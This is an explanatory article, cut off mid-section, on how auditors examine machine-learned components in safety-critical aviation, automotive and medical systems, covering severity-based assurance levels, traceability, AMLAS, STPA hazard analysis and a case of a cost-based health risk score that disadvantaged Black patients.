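# Auditing machine-learned components in safety-critical systems, stage by stage

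## Learned components in safety-critical systems and how such systems are approved

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by an expert committee of the US National Academies, defines a safety-critical system as an engineered system whose failure or malfunction can physically harm people, property or the environment. Examples include an airliner's collision avoidance system and a radiation therapy machine. Both turn information about the world into decisions, and a wrong decision can kill someone.

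Engineers have become very good at building such systems. The National Academies cite an industry figure of 0.11 for fatality risk per million commercial jet flights in 2022. At that rate, a person could take a flight every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident. The methods behind this record assume that people wrote the software. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from a programmer's code, so it breaks that assumption. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes classical algorithms, whose behaviour is determined by instructions, from learned ones, whose behaviour is determined by data.

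A neural network that finds the runway in a camera image would be a learned component in aviation. It would be one part among thousands, and the authority approves the whole aircraft. In medicine, a learned component such as a network that marks possible tumours on a scan may be nearly the whole product. In both cases, people define the problem, build a model of the world, and then choose an algorithm. An outside examiner can ask for evidence about each step, but cannot find a large neural network's errors by inspecting its internals.

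### Audit, verification, validation and certification

The National Academies use an old engineers' formula to distinguish verification, which is checking that the system was built correctly, from validation, which is checking that the right system was built. For example, an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein, may have to stop when it detects an air bubble above a certain size. Verification is checking that the pump stops for bubbles above that size. Validation is checking that the size limit is right for the patients who will use the pump, including newborns.

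A learned component can easily pass the first check and fail the second. The committee describes a network that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow behind the bears. If the bears in the test pictures also appear in snow, such a network can meet its accuracy requirement and still fail to recognize bears when there is no snow.

An audit is a structured examination of documents and evidence by someone other than the developer of the component. The auditor reads the hazard analysis, requirements, data records and test reports, and checks whether they support the developer's claims. Often the developer has already organized this material into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The National Academies also want the company's own verification and validation team to be separate from the teams that write the requirements and build the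 system. For learned components, they want that team to set its own data requirements and collect its own data.

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets its requirements. For medical devices, the usual terms are clearance, approval or conformity assessment. Engineers also use "certification" more loosely. Delseny and colleagues, for example, apply it to work that need not involve an outside authority. According to the National Academies, the US aviation regulator generally gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while its counterpart for road vehicles more often does so near the end.

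### How severity sets the rigour of the work

No system is perfectly safe, so safety engineers try to reduce risk to a level that society tolerates. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, which means that more severe failures have to be rarer.

The scale for large airliners has five classes, listed in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). This guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how a manufacturer can show compliance with the airworthiness rules. The last column of the table adds the matching software levels from DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software.

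| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude | Software level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | $10^{-7}$ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possibly injuries | $10^{-5}$ or less | C |
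| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | $10^{-3}$ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

Each probability is an average, calculated by dividing the number of times the failure is expected to occur over the life of all aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The FAA treats these numbers as an aid to engineering judgement, and meeting them provides some of the evidence a design needs, but not necessarily all of it. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, regardless of its probability.

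The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the one-in-a-billion target by starting from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all the aircraft's systems together, or $10^{-7}$ per hour. It assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the goal equally among them gives each condition $10^{-9}$ per hour. The 100 is a round assumption, so the target is a convention with a sensible origin but little precision.

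Testing alone cannot demonstrate a failure probability as low as $10^{-9}$ per hour. If a component has a failure probability of $p$ per hour, the chance that it survives $n$ hours is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5 percent when $n$ is about $3/p$. To claim $10^{-9}$ with 95 percent confidence, a tester would therefore need three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one test rig. Hardware engineers avoid this problem by combining the measured failure rates of independent parts. They cannot do the same with software, because a design error is present in every copy and causes a failure whenever the triggering input occurs.

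Aviation regulates how complex systems are developed, because testing them exhaustively is impossible or impractical. The FAA accepts development assurance, which consists of planned activities that justify confidence that errors in requirements, design and implementation have been found and corrected. The more severe the effects of a malfunction, the more rigorous these activities must be. For software, the required rigor is expressed as a level from A to E. Level A has the most objectives, and more of the checking must be done by someone other than the author. At level E, the standard requires almost nothing. The level records how carefully the software was developed, but a failure rate can't be derived from it.

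Medical software has a similar scheme, with fewer levels and no probabilities. It is part of IEC 62304, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for how manufacturers develop and maintain the software in their devices. MathWorks' *What Is IEC 62304?*, a software vendor's guide, describes class A as software whose failure cannot injure anyone, class B as software whose failure could cause a non-serious injury, and class C as software whose failure could cause serious injury or death. An amendment to the standard, IEC's *Medical device software*, added a risk-based approach to this classification. A draft second edition would replace the three classes with two levels, the lower one corresponding to class A and the higher one to classes B and C, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025).

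A severity class applies to a function, regardless of how the function is implemented. A neural network that takes over a level A function therefore needs level A evidence, and traceability is a large part of that evidence.

### Traceability, and why trained weights break it

Traceability is a documented chain from each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the test that checks it. In an invented example, the aircraft-level requirement is to warn the crew if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with the landing gear up. The corresponding software requirement is to raise an alert when the height reading is under 500 feet and the gear signal is anything other than "locked down". A programmer turns this into a detailed requirement on two named variables and then into one conditional statement. A tester writes test cases at 499 and 501 feet.

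An auditor can follow this chain down from the requirements to check whether anyone forgot one, or up from a line of code to learn why it exists. A line with no requirement above it is suspect, since it may do something nobody asked for.

Now consider the network that finds runways. Its program code is short, mostly multiplication and addition, and it traces without trouble to a requirement to do that arithmetic. This tells the auditor almost nothing, because the behaviour sits in the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that a training algorithm has adjusted step by step to shrink a loss:

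$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training picture, $y_i$ is the right answer for it, $f_w$ is the network with weights $w$, and $\ell$ is the penalty for the distance between the network's answer and the right one. Each picture can affect many weights at once, and each answer depends on many weights. If one requirement is that the network finds the runway in light fog, an auditor cannot point to a line of code that fulfils it. Removing that requirement from the document would not make any particular weight redundant.

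A second difficulty is that the formula's averaging gives rare cases little weight in training, even the deadly ones that the severity scheme treats most strictly. If fog appears in one picture in a thousand, a network that fails on every foggy picture loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

Even flawless code leaves a gap between the function that the engineers wanted and the one they got. Delseny and colleagues divide this gap into three errors:

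- Approximation error arises because the chosen family of functions may not contain the wanted one.
- Estimation error arises because the training set is only a sample of the possible inputs.
- Optimisation error arises because training may stop at weights that are not the best available.

A code review catches none of these problems. It can confirm that the training program does what its author intended, but the trained component may still be unfit for its job.

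The National Academies describe a learned component's specification as a set of training examples, in place of the written functional specification that a conventional component has. Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so this specification is always incomplete. Safety then depends on the network's answers varying smoothly, so that an input between training examples gets an answer between theirs. On this view, a reviewer who reads only documents will not notice wrong requirements, which are mislabelled pictures, or missing requirements, which are missing kinds of picture.

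People still write requirements for learned components, such as finding the runway from a given distance, in given light conditions, with at most a given number of misses. A tester can trace each requirement to a test. Traceability is lost only one level further down, between the requirement and whatever inside the network meets it, where training data take the place of written specifications. The committee wants designers to specify in writing how much training data a component needs and along which dimensions the data must vary.

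The aerospace industry has examined this mismatch. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International, assessed whether existing standards were compatible with the usual way of developing learned components and outlined what a new standard would require.

### What the National Academies study concluded

The committee's task was to set a research agenda, so its study is stronger on what is missing than on what an authority could accept today. It describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024 and covers physical systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, but not chatbots. The funder Open Philanthropy supported the National Academies in the work.

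The National Academies report's first finding is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, which the two groups must reconcile. The researchers mostly improve the performance of single components on benchmarks and seldom write formal specifications or analyse failure modes. Safety engineers expect components to be interpretable, traceable, highly accurate and robust, all of which are still open research problems for learned components. The report also finds that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, and that engineers must redesign them to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system should work. Foundation models, which are very large networks pre-trained on broad data, are furthest from meeting these standards because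 their scale has so far made explanation and traceability virtually impossible.

To show the size of the gap, the National Academies compared 97.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with the $10^{-9}$ error rate that safety engineers expect. The comparison is loose because the first figure counts wrong answers per picture, while aviation's $10^{-9}$ counts dangerous failures per hour. A network that processes ten pictures a second gives 36,000 answers an hour. An isolated wrong answer may do no harm, because the next picture corrects it, but a systematic one recurs in every frame. Still, it is hard to think of a conversion that would close the gap, and a better classifier would not close it either, since even 99.9 percent accuracy means one error per thousand pictures. The committee's conclusion that existing learning methods cannot bridge the gap alone holds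 despite the mismatched units.

The committee therefore looks to the rest of the system. Engineers can add other sensors, such as radar and lidar, for when the camera fails. How much this helps depends on whether the detectors fail independently. Two detectors that each miss 3 percent of objects would together miss 0.09 percent if their misses were independent, and six such detectors would get below $10^{-9}$. But fog degrades several cameras at once, and two networks trained on the same pictures will probably miss some of the same objects. In aviation, the FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and a single failure must never be catastrophic.

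A learned component can also output a confidence level with each answer, so that the system can slow down, look again or hand over to something else when confidence is low. This works only if the confidence levels are calibrated, so that 99 percent of the answers given with 99 percent confidence are right. The National Academies' scheme also gives each learned component a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. Engineers can estimate how well the detector works by holding back some known unusual inputs and testing it on them. The estimate assumes that future unusual inputs will resemble the ones held back, and the committee concedes that nobody can test this assumption before deployment.

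The committee proposes that designers break the ODD into a catalogue of scenarios and set an accuracy target for each, so that training can no longer sacrifice accuracy on the rare ones. It expects all this to require what the National Academies call a new engineering discipline, along with new standards and regulations. In March 2026, well after the study's cut-off date, the New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the difficulty of integrating machine learning into safety-critical applications had sharply limited its productive effect and would continue to do so. That is a forecast from a policy paper, and the authorities' own rules are better evidence of what is possible.

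The National Academies committee says manufacturers should demonstrate that a system is sufficiently safe before it goes into broad use, rather than leaving investigators to find out after accidents. Because a learned component's performance can degrade as its surroundings change, the committee also wants monitoring in the deployed system and periodic re-evaluation by auditors.

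## The three stages of a decision and where learning enters

When a system gives a wrong answer, an auditor has to work out which part of the engineering to re-examine. It helps to split the decision into problem definition, modelling and algorithm choice, and a single formula shows where to make the cuts:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} \sum_{s} P(s \mid o, a)\, C(s, a)$$

Here $o$ is the observation (what the sensors report), $a$ is an action the system could take, and $s$ is an outcome. $P(s \mid o, a)$ is the probability of that outcome given the observation and the action, and $C(s, a)$ is the cost of taking that action and getting that outcome. For each action, the system averages the costs of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It then takes the action with the lowest average.

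This is ordinary decision theory with costs treated as negative utilities. Lecture slides from TU Wien (2024) define the expected utility of an action as the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the evidence, and a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. According to *One-Off Decisions*, a textbook section, the theory assumes that the agent knows its possible actions, that each action leads to a probability distribution over outcomes, and that utilities express the agent's preferences.

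In a safety-critical system, engineers have to supply all of this, and they do so in three stages. In problem definition, they choose the set of actions and the cost $C$, and fix the operating conditions and the human's role. In modelling, they obtain the probabilities $P$. In algorithm choice, they decide how to find the minimum. A computer may evaluate the sum on the spot, look up an answer computed in advance, or run a network that approximates the answer. This three-stage scheme is a convenient way to organise an audit, but no authority requires it.

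### One missing alert, three possible faults

Suppose a cockpit system can either alert the pilot or stay silent. (All the numbers here are invented.) An alert costs 1, because it distracts the pilot and may lead to a needless manoeuvre, and it always prevents the collision. A collision costs 1000, and without an alert its probability is 0.002. Silence therefore costs 2 on average, so the system should alert. Any of three faults can suppress the alert:

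| Case | Stage at fault | Cost of alerting | Computed cost of silence | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fault | None | 1 | 0.002 × 1000 = 2 | Alert |
| Collision cost set at 400 | Problem definition | 1 | 0.002 × 400 = 0.8 | Silence |
| Probability estimated at 0.0005 | Modelling | 1 | 0.0005 × 1000 = 0.5 | Silence |
| Approximation returns 0.9 instead of 2 | Algorithm choice | 1 | 0.9 | Silence |

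The same alert would be missing from the flight log in each faulty case, but the auditor would have to do quite different work to find each cause.

The collision cost of 400 is a judgement that no measurement can refute. The auditor has to ask who chose it, which harms it covers, and whether the people at risk would accept it. Restating the cost as a threshold gives pilots and regulators a number they can debate. With an alert cost of 1, a collision cost of 1000 means the system alerts when the probability of a collision exceeds 1 in 1000. A collision cost of 400 raises that threshold to 1 in 400.

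The probability of 0.0005 is a claim about the world, so the auditor needs data to check it. Over 10,000 comparable encounters without an alert, the estimate implies 5 collisions and the true value implies 20. Nobody will stage those encounters with real aircraft, so most of the evidence must come from simulation, and the auditor must also examine the simulator.

The auditor can check the 0.9 by arithmetic alone, without making a judgement or knowing a fact about the world. Multiplying 0.002 by 1000 gives 2, so the approximation is wrong. The difficulty is the number of inputs, since an approximation can be right for a million of them and wrong for the next.

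Faults can also cancel out. If the collision cost is 400 but the model overestimates every probability by half, the computed cost of silence is 0.003 × 400 = 1.2, and the system correctly alerts. A test of this encounter would pass, but the system alerts only when the true probability exceeds about 0.0017, so it stays silent when the probability is between 0.001 and 0.0017. An auditor who checks the cost and the probabilities separately would catch both mistakes.

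The formula does not account for how well its probabilities are known. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) defines risk as expected cost, which is the sum in the formula. It distinguishes risk from epistemic uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown or only partly known, and counts a system as safe only if its designers have reduced both. An engineer could enter 0.002 after studying a million encounters, or after studying 500 encounters with one collision, and the output would be the same. In the second case, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.00005 to 0.011, so the data do not show whether the true value is above or below the alert threshold. An auditor therefore needs the evidence behind $P$ as well as its value.

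### Finding the learned components

Learning can enter at any stage. In modelling, the typical learned component is a detector or a probability estimate. In algorithm choice, it may be a network that replaces a large table of precomputed actions, as in some collision avoidance systems. Learning in the problem definition is easy to overlook because people usually set costs by hand. But some systems have too many possible outcomes for anyone to assign a cost to each, and for these Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend characterising the costs from data, which makes $C$ a learned component too.

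An auditor can locate the learned components in three steps:

1. List the artefacts of each stage. For problem definition, these include the list of actions, the costs or severity classes, the operating conditions and the safety requirements. For modelling, they include detectors, trackers, probability tables and simulators. For algorithm choice, they include the solver, table or network that produces the action, and the version that runs on the final hardware.
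2. For each artefact, ask whether any number in it came from fitting to data. If so, ask which data, who collected and labelled them, and who did the fitting.
3. Trace what depends on each fitted artefact, both on the way to the action and in the evidence for safety.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe an imaginary self-driving car that is good to practise on. It has to stop at stop signs on British roads. A camera feeds an object detector, the detector updates a database of nearby objects, and a decision component reads the database and operates the brakes, accelerator and steering. An auditor's list might begin like this:

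| Artefact | Stage | Fitted to data? | What depends on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop-sign requirements | Problem definition | No. Engineers derive them from braking distances and the expected number of signs | Everything below |
| Object detector | Modelling | Yes, on images from Germany and synthetic images of rain, starting from the weights of a driverless truck | Object database, decision component, brakes |
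| Object database | Modelling | To be asked. The tracking may use fitted settings | Decision component |
| Decision component | Algorithm choice | To be asked. It could be a set of rules or another network | Brakes, accelerator, steering |
| Compressed detector for the car's computer | Algorithm choice | Yes, by conversion from the original detector | Same as the detector |

The detector shows why the auditor should ask detailed questions about data. A developer who answered "we trained it on labelled street images" would leave out the truck's training data, which shaped the starting weights. Someone also has to find and remove the signs in the German images that do not exist in Britain.

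The object database has a finite capacity and has to merge or discard objects, so a detector that reports too many false objects might cause a real one to be lost. For test evidence, Paterson and colleagues allow testers to alter existing pictures when they have no real pictures of, say, a half-hidden sign in fog at night. If the tool that adds the fog is itself a learned component, the test result also depends on that tool, so it belongs on the list.

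### Three other ways to divide the work

The car comes from a paper on AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building the safety case for one learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) set out the original version, which has six stages: scoping, requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. Assurance runs in parallel with development, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem. At the end of each stage, the developers fill in a template argument, a diagram that links claims to evidence. Every artefact has a letter (V is the trained model, for instance), so an auditor can trace any claim to the document that supports it.

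In scoping, engineers derive the component's requirements from the safety requirements of the whole system. For the stop-sign detector, they start with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful human driver. They then allow for the number of signs on the road, the camera's frame rate and the braking distance. From these they conclude that the detector must find a stop sign in 95 percent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in less than 1 percent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

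These numbers can only be judged together with the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, an error rate just under 1 percent means a false stop sign every three or four seconds, so the decision component must not brake based on a single frame. How testers count the 95 percent also matters, because if they count over all signs together, a detector could miss one sign in twenty completely and still pass.

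The requirements stage turns these demands into quantities developers can measure on a model. Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard score for object detectors combines misses, false alarms and accuracy of position. A detector can reach the minimum and still fail on one of these parts, so developers must also show that a detector with this score meets all three original requirements. The score must hold across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage. The ranges in the example allow 1,728 combinations, and the data requirements call for samples of every viable one.

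During model learning, the developers train many candidate models. Several may meet the requirements, some with fewer misses and others with fewer false alarms, and the developers pick the best trade-off. This choice sets part of $C$ in the formula. The developers record it in the model development log, so an auditor who looks for costs only in the hazard analysis would miss it.

Verification uses data that the developers have not seen, including deliberately hard cases, and adds formal proof where the network is small enough. Deployment covers the move to the car's own computer, which stores the weights at lower precision, so the team has to repeat the verification there. It also covers monitoring, which showed that the network in a prostate cancer system already in clinical use could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue. Nobody had listed this hazard during design,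 and its discovery led to a re-evaluation of the original hazard analysis.

AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given, so it has to be used within a wider safety method. It is designed mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before it goes into use. Teams have applied it to a pedestrian emergency braking system and a wildfire alert system, among others. These applications show that engineers can carry out the method, but Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well it works. They also list the choice of precise safety metrics as an open question.

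Delseny and colleagues start earlier, with the safety assessment that produces the requirements. Their ten steps are:

1. safety assessment
2. system architecture
3. safety requirements and assurance levels
4. component specification
5. data selection and validation
6. model selection, training and verification
7. implementation
8. component verification
9. integration
10. operation and maintenance

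Delseny and colleagues follow the order of development, as does the W-shaped process of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They attach seven challenges to the steps where they mainly arise. For instance, they place probabilistic assessment under the safety assessment and resilience under the architecture.

They also compare the model's uncertainty with the risk the system can accept. If the uncertainty is much higher, following the development standards more carefully won't help, and something independent of the model has to catch its errors. If the two are similar, the model's errors and ordinary engineering mistakes together must stay within the accepted risk. If the uncertainty is much lower, engineering mistakes dominate and the existing standards are enough.

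Dividing an audit by development step can hide a difference that matters to the auditor. A network that estimates the probability of a collision and one that approximates a table of precomputed actions both go through the same data selection, training and verification steps. But the table supplies the right answer for every entry, so testers can check the network that approximates it as often as they like. The right answers for the collision network have to come from real-world observations, and there may be few of them. The three-stage scheme therefore puts the two networks in different stages.

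*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a running system does into four functions: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. Acquisition supplies the observation $o$, analysis supplies $P$, and action selection finds the minimum. None of the four supplies the cost $C$, because people usually set it before the system is switched on.

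This scheme shows more clearly than the development processes where the human is involved. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The cockpit system automates everything up to the alert and leaves the manoeuvre to the pilot, so the assumption that an alert always prevents the collision is an assumption about the pilot. If pilots ignore one alert in ten, the average loss from alerting is 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2, which is better than silence. If they ignore half of the alerts, the average loss is 2, and alerting is no better than silence. The pilot's behaviour therefore belongs in $P$, and an auditor should ask for data on it.

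### Networks trained from sensor to action

*Impacts of machine learning on work*, which applies the same four functions to machine learning, notes that analysis and action selection together match an action to a set of input conditions. A single network can learn that match directly, for example from camera image to steering command. This is attractive because training can adjust every part of the network to improve the final action, whereas the interfaces between separate modules may discard useful information. But such a network need not have any part that holds $P$ or $C$, so it seems to merge the three stages into one.

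Decision theory supports the objection. The lecture slides *Rational Decisions* point out that an agent can be rational, in the sense of maximising expected utility, without ever representing utilities or probabilities. Testing cannot recover them from the agent's decisions either. In the cockpit example, the decision depends only on the product of the probability and the collision cost. A network that behaves as if every probability were twice its true value and the collision cost were 500, half its true value, would give the same alerts as one with both numbers right.

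Still, people made choices about data, operating conditions and how bad each kind of error would be before the network existed, and an auditor can examine those choices separately. One of them is the training objective, where Varshney and Alemzadeh see an advantage over other fields of safety because machine learning developers have to write the loss function down. They also warn that the usual loss functions measure an abstract distance between prediction and truth, which may have little to do with harm. Suppose the cockpit network learns to predict collisions from raw sensor data, with a loss that counts every wrong prediction equally. The best network would then alert only when the probability of a collision exceeded 0.5, although a collision is so much worse than a false alarm that it should alert at 0.001. An auditor could find this mistake by reading one line of the training program.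 A mistake like this is harder to find if the network learns by copying human operators, because then nobody has written down how bad a collision would be. The auditor can only ask who the operators were and whether their priorities were right.

An auditor can also inspect the training data. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that where the data contain no examples, the network's behaviour depends entirely on assumptions built into the chosen family of functions. Competent pilots rarely come close to a collision, so recordings of them will contain few close encounters. An auditor can count these encounters without looking inside the network.

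People also still write down the operating conditions, and an auditor can check whether the system detects when it has left them. People also write the outer checks, such as a conventional emergency brake with its own radar, and an auditor can examine these too. Hawkins and colleagues accept that redundancy from components that are not learned can reduce what must be proved about the learned one. Another outer check is the reject option, in which the network gives no answer and a human takes over. This suits slow decisions, but when a system has only milliseconds, Varshney and Alemzadeh see no alternative to stopping in some reasonable way. They also warn against using closeness to the boundary between two answers as the trigger for rejection, as is usual, because that distance means little where training data are sparse.

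The auditor can still test the network as a whole from the outside. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods for this.

Some practical evidence suggests that auditing around a merged decision is possible. Paterson and colleagues describe applying AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. The system uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns a policy from the rewards that follow its actions. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers jointly defined unsafe treatment scenarios and derived requirements and constraints from them, some of which applied to the training. Defining the scope and requirements was a significant challenge. That work is part of problem definition, which stays intact when the later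 stages merge.

With a merged network, the auditor mainly loses the ability to diagnose failures. If the network fails to alert, nobody can tell whether it misjudged the probability or undervalued the collision. The auditor also cannot check intermediate requirements, such as a rule that the car must locate a stop sign to within 1.2 metres, unless the developers add an output for the sign's position. Repairs are harder too. Raising the collision cost from 400 to 1000 means editing one number in a modular system, but a merged network has to be retrained, and the old test results are then weak evidence of how it will behave. An explanation produced after the fact does not restore the separate stages because, as Varshney and Alemzadeh note, it is not the rule the network uses.

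Delseny and colleagues would require less of developers at the intermediate steps if a formal proof at the end covers the top-level requirements, and more if the final verification is weak. Both options are difficult for a single network that runs from camera to steering. Paterson and colleagues say that formal methods do not yet scale to many of the networks in industrial use. A merged network also gives developers fewer intermediate artefacts to examine. The safety case then has to rely mostly on the outer checks.

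## Auditing the problem definition

The problem definition consists of six choices. Document names differ between industries, but these are the usual places to look:

| Choice | Where to look | What to ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The decision and the available actions | Concept of operations; for a medical device, the statement of intended use | Do the actions include doing nothing and handing over to a person? |
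| The harms | Hazard analysis | Whose losses does it count? |
| The weight of each harm | Severity classes in the risk assessment; cost or loss function in the training code | Do the two rank errors in the same order? |
| The target variable, which is the quantity the network learns to predict | Data requirements and labelling instructions | If the network predicted this perfectly, who could still come to harm? |
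| The operating conditions | ODD description | How will the system notice that it has left them? |
| The human's role | Operating procedures and training material | What does the person have to notice, and how fast? |

An undocumented choice is itself an audit finding. For example, every network trained on labelled data has a target variable. If nobody recorded why it was chosen, an engineer may simply have picked a column that was easy to get.

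The question about operating conditions is hard because the system has to detect whether those conditions hold. A car that may drive only in clear weather, for example, has to recognise fog. The National Academies point out that if it does so with a camera and a neural network, that detector also makes errors, which can threaten safety.

### From a function to a requirement

The National Academies break a functional safety assessment into eight steps, and the first four produce most of the problem definition: analyse the hazards, assess their risks, develop mitigations and write the safety requirements. An airliner's autobrake, which brakes the wheels after landing without a pilot pressing the pedals, makes a small example. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, work through the same function. Suppose that a manufacturer wants a neural network to recognise touchdown in camera pictures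 and tell the autobrake when to start. (The network, the severity classes and the numbers are invented.)

The analyst starts with the function, which is to slow the aircraft after touchdown, and asks how it could fail. For each failure, the analyst works out the effect in each phase of flight, assigns a severity class, and reads the allowed probability from the aviation scale:

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Requirement, per flight hour |
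| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No braking on landing, and the crew knows | Pilots use the pedals and stop a little later | Minor | $10^{-3}$ or less |
| No braking on landing, and the crew does not know | Aircraft may run off the end of a short runway | Hazardous | $10^{-7}$ or less |
| Unwanted braking late in the take-off run | Aircraft is too slow to fly and too fast to stop | Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ or less, and never from a single failure |

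The first two rows differ only in what the crew knows, so another requirement is that the autobrake must warn the pilots when it isn't working.

The third row has to become a requirement on the network. With flights of two hours, $10^{-9}$ per flight hour allows two unwanted brakings in a billion take-offs. To support that claim for the network alone with 95 percent confidence, testers would need 1.5 billion take-offs without a false touchdown signal. The designers therefore add a conventional switch that blocks the autobrake while the throttle levers are forward. If the switch fails on one take-off in 100,000, and if it fails independently of the network, the network may give a false signal on one take-off in 5,000:

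$$\frac{2 \times 10^{-9}}{10^{-5}} = 2 \times 10^{-4}$$

Some 15,000 take-offs without a false signal would support that figure, which a manufacturer could actually collect.

An auditor can check the arithmetic in minutes. Checking whether the switch and the network fail independently takes longer. Because the three existing rows are correct, it is even harder to notice that the table has no row for braking on one side only, which could pull the aircraft off the runway.

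### What STPA adds

The table starts from failures, but an accident can happen even when no component fails. Leveson and Thomas describe one involving a Tupolev that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not trigger, and the thrust reversers, which use engine power to slow the aircraft, did not deploy. The pilots thought the reversers had deployed as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment.

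System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson introduced, looks for such cases by treating safety as a problem of control. It has four steps:

1. List the losses that stakeholders will not accept and the hazards that lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, such as two aircraft flying too close together. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint: the aircraft must keep a minimum distance.
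2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what, and of the feedback that comes back. Pilots, managers and software all appear in it.
3. For each command, ask when it would be hazardous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Find out why a controller might do any of these things, and why a correct command might have no effect.

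Applying the third step to the autobrake's brake command produces the rows in the table and others. Braking may start too late after touchdown or stop before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed. Leveson and Thomas also list braking on one side only, the row missing from the table.

A learned component matters most in the fourth step. Every controller acts on a process model, which is its current picture of the thing it controls, and the slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* note that accidents often occur when this picture is wrong. The Tupolev's pilots had a wrong picture of the reversers. The camera network supplies the autobrake's picture, and STPA helps an auditor sort the network's possible errors by their consequences. A false touchdown signal is harmless at the gate but can be fatal late in the take-off run, and an overall accuracy figure would count the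 two errors equally.

Analysts can treat people in the same way. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists what they look for when assessing a human operator: missing, late or unclear feedback, a mistaken idea of how the system behaves, and errors in the written procedures. According to *RL-STPA* (2026), the steps map clearly onto engineered components, but analysts have to reinterpret them for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

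Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison their method, STPA, found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. One such comparison reworked the wheel-brake example from ARP 4761, the aviation industry's guideline for safety assessment. The mailing-list thread *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* quotes its conclusion that STPA identified hazards the guideline's process omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. Ladkin (2014), replying in the thread, agreed that engineers need better methods than the traditional ones but was wary of generalising from this result. His caution seems right, since a guideline's worked example is meant to illustrate a process and may leave out hazards that a real project would catch. An FAA report summarises a joint effort in which experts from the FAA, EASA, NASA and other bodies learned STPA and evaluated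 its use in safety assessment and certification.

### A wrong target that passed its tests

Hazard analysis can still miss a problem when a network does exactly what its developers asked but they asked for the wrong thing. In the best-documented case, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that selected American patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

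The study used records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software calculated each patient's risk score from a year of insurance claims and did not use race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The software referred other patients above the 55th to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

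The score was meant to find people with complex health needs, but its target variable was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. Cost was a plausible target because the programme aimed partly to save money, insurers record costs well, and sicker people usually cost more. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost.

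By that measure, the software treated both groups alike. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost \$35,541 on average and White patients \$34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The health system spent \$1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on an equally ill White patient. Obermeyer and colleagues name possible reasons, including poorer access to care, lower trust in the health system and discrimination.

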